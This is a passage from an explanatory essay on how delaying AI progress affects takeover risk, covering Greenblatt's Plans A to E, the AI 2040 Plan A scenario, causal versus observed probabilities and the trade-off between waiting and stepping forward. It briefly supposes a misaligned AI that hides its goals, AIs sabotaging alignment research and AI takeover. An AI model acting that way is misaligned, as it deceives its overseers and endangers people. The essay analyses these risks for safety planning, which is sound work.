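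### Plans that buy time

Progress could also be slow because people decide to slow it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts possible futures into five scenarios by how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
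| C | The leading AI company | Its lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team in a company that mostly isn't interested | A little computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from E to A would lower the total risk by 6.8 points. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. This makes sense if Plan A is hard to bring about, because the value of an effort depends on how much it changes a plan's probability as well as how much safer that plan is.

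In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed version of such a future, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, unlike *AI 2027*, is a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that each can check the other is keeping, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI reaches the TED-AI level in the mid-2030s and stays there while researchers work on alignment, which stretches the gap between the TED-AI and superintelligence milestones to several years.

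Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that even if the world follows the plan, the risk of total catastrophe is roughly 15%, which he compared to Russian roulette (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The plan's authors give a 5% to 20% chance that something like it happens. Kokotajlo also thinks that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on us. If the risk without the plan is 60%, for example, a 5% chance of the plan happening lowers the total risk to 58%, and a 20% chance lowers it to 51%.

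He thinks a few months wouldn't be enough, for several reasons. A misaligned AI could hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on finding and fixing each failure. They will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Safety measures themselves also take time.

But he doesn't think a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone. He is counting on vast numbers of AIs that are as good as human researchers, think a hundred times as fast and honestly want to help. They might solve the problem in a few years. The plan therefore depends on AIs at the TED-AI level already being trustworthy. A longer pause wouldn't help much if they were sabotaging the research.

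Kokotajlo's 15% is about twice Greenblatt's 7% for a delay of similar length. Part of the difference may be that "total catastrophe" covers more than an AI takeover. Kokotajlo also worries, for instance, about a few people using AI to seize power. His figure is higher than the LEAP experts' 10% for *rapid* progress, though they counted only disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, and an AI could take over without killing that many people. The three sources agree that slower progress is safer, but their estimates differ so much that the choice of forecaster affects the estimated risk as much as the pace does.

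### Where to spend a delay

If a company or a government can delay progress for only a limited time, it has to choose which stage to lengthen. Suppose an early stage has a 4% risk, or 2% with an extra year, and a later stage has a 30% risk, or 15% with an extra year. The total risk is 31% if the extra year goes to the early stage and 18% if it goes to the later one. The two stage risks are linked because a year used for one stage isn't available for the other.

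The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* comes to a similar conclusion for Plan C. Developers could pause at the point where they might lose control of any smarter AI. The roadmap instead favors accepting some of that danger to save more time for a safe *handoff*, the step at which people entrust the work to AIs. This is a bet that the later danger is larger and that extra time would do more to reduce it. If the earlier stage turned out to be the deadly one, saving the delay for later would be a serious mistake.

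### A cause of danger or a sign of it

Slow progress could be associated with low risk because the extra time makes people safer, or because progress tends to be slow in worlds that were safe anyway. The two explanations can produce identical forecasts, but only the first implies that deliberately slowing AI down would reduce the risk.

In a hypothetical example, two worlds are equally likely. In the dangerous one, AI improves itself easily, the gap has an 80% chance of being short, and the risk is 40%. In the safe one, the gap has a 20% chance of being short, and the risk is 5%. Within each world, the risk is the same whether the gap is short or long. Someone who learns only that the gap is short should put the risk at 33%, and someone who learns only that it is long should put it at 12%. Yet a treaty that made every gap long would leave the total risk at 22.5%, because it would not change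 which world we are in.

Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(catastrophe | long gap) and the second as P(catastrophe | do(long gap)), where "do" means somebody has forced the gap to be long. A forecaster needs the first kind to calculate a total risk. Averaging 33% and 12% gives the correct total, 22.5%, even though the length of the gap has no effect. A government needs the second kind to decide whether to slow down.

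The LEAP experts' figures are the first kind, and their reasons suggest that some of the difference is causal. But an expert who imagines slow progress probably also imagines that current methods have run into some obstacle and that AI remains a tool. A law that slowed the companies down wouldn't create that obstacle, so AI could quickly become dangerous once the law lapsed. The law would therefore probably lower the risk by less than the fivefold difference between the two scenarios suggests.

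Similarly, Greenblatt's plans differ in political will as well as in time. Governments able to arrange a ten-year delay would probably also make companies spend heavily on safety and share what they learn. This extra effort could account for most of the 68-percentage-point difference in risk between Plans A and E. Forcing a delay on companies that still didn't care about safety might leave the risk much closer to 75% than to 7%. But campaigners can try to create political will, and if they succeeded, they would get the extra effort as well as the delay.

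The confusion can also hide a benefit. Suppose a pause halves the risk in both of the worlds above, from 40% to 20% in the dangerous one and from 5% to 2.5% in the safe one. Suppose also that governments pause only when frightened, which happens 60% of the time in the dangerous world and 20% in the safe one. The risk is then 15.6% given a pause and 16.7% without one, so pausing looks almost useless even though it halves the risk in each world.

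Some proposed pauses have no fixed end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence by treaty, and *AI 2040* lets its pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Under rules like these, the pause lasts longest when alignment is hardest. A very long pause would therefore suggest that alignment is hard, even though pausing would still be the safest response.

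### When waiting adds risk

The simplest objection to long gaps between milestones is that the world remains at risk during them. Gan distinguishes *state hazard*, which builds up every month, from *step hazard*, which comes with each gain in capability. A longer gap can increase the first while reducing the second. Suppose the step to the next milestone has a 40% risk if developers take it at once, every two years of preparation halve that risk, and living with the current AI has a 1% risk each year.

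| Length of the stage | Risk from the step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No time | 40% | 40% |
| 2 years | 20% | 22% |
| 5 years | 7% | 12% |
| 8 years | 2.5% | 10% |
| 20 years | 0.04% | 18% |

The best length is about eight years. If the yearly risk is 3%, the best length falls to between four and five years, and the total risk is about 20%. These numbers are invented, but arguing for a particular delay requires some estimate of both kinds of risk.

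The yearly risk might be considerable in *AI 2040*, because society changes quickly during the wait. The economy grows by about 85% between 2032 and 2033, and governments then limit it to doubling once a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Kokotajlo expects people to be rich but often bewildered, and political factions to break up and re-form around new issues. He also notes that people will still think at their ordinary speed. If adapting to AI takes human thought, ten years of such change may give society less chance to adapt than ten ordinary years would.

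A reader on Astral Codex Ten objected that the deal itself could be the danger. If politicians having too much power is a worse problem than advanced AI, giving them more power to control AI makes things worse. The plan is meant to prevent this by making AI research public and letting other companies and countries catch up. That should help against a secret project, but the governments enforcing the deal would still be very powerful.

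Another danger is that computing power keeps accumulating during a pause. If the deal then collapses, the race resumes with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and the next stage could be far shorter than it would have been without a deal. To guard against this, Kokotajlo's plan calls for destroying the data centers built since the deal if it breaks down. It is unclear whether governments would destroy their most valuable equipment at that point.

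Whether a deal reduces the risk depends on how likely it is to collapse. Suppose the risk is 50% with no deal, 15% with a deal that holds and 80% with one that collapses. The deal then increases the overall risk if its chance of collapsing is above about 54%. Kokotajlo's 15% may already allow for some collapses, in which case the risk under a deal that holds would be below 15%.

Attempts to delay superhuman AI by limiting giant data centers may also fail. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter predicted that researchers would find and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict researchers from sharing ideas, which is nearly the opposite of the plan's openness. The reply in defense of the plan was that it does try to slow the discovery of better algorithms, and that secrecy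 would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm. Each could run a superintelligence in secret, and neither would know whether the other was doing so.

Others in the discussion thought the plan was too short. The AI Futures Project includes a "Plan S" for people who want a much longer pause, and concedes that Plan S might be better than Plan A. One commenter wanted to use the extra time to make people more intelligent before anyone attempted superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubted that most people would use such technology even within 60 years, and pointed out that a small group of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. They disagree partly about how hard alignment is. If AI researchers can solve alignment in a few years, the risk stops falling soon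 after the pause begins, and the rest of a long pause mostly adds state hazard. If alignment needs people smarter than anyone alive today, the risk may hardly fall for the first few decades.
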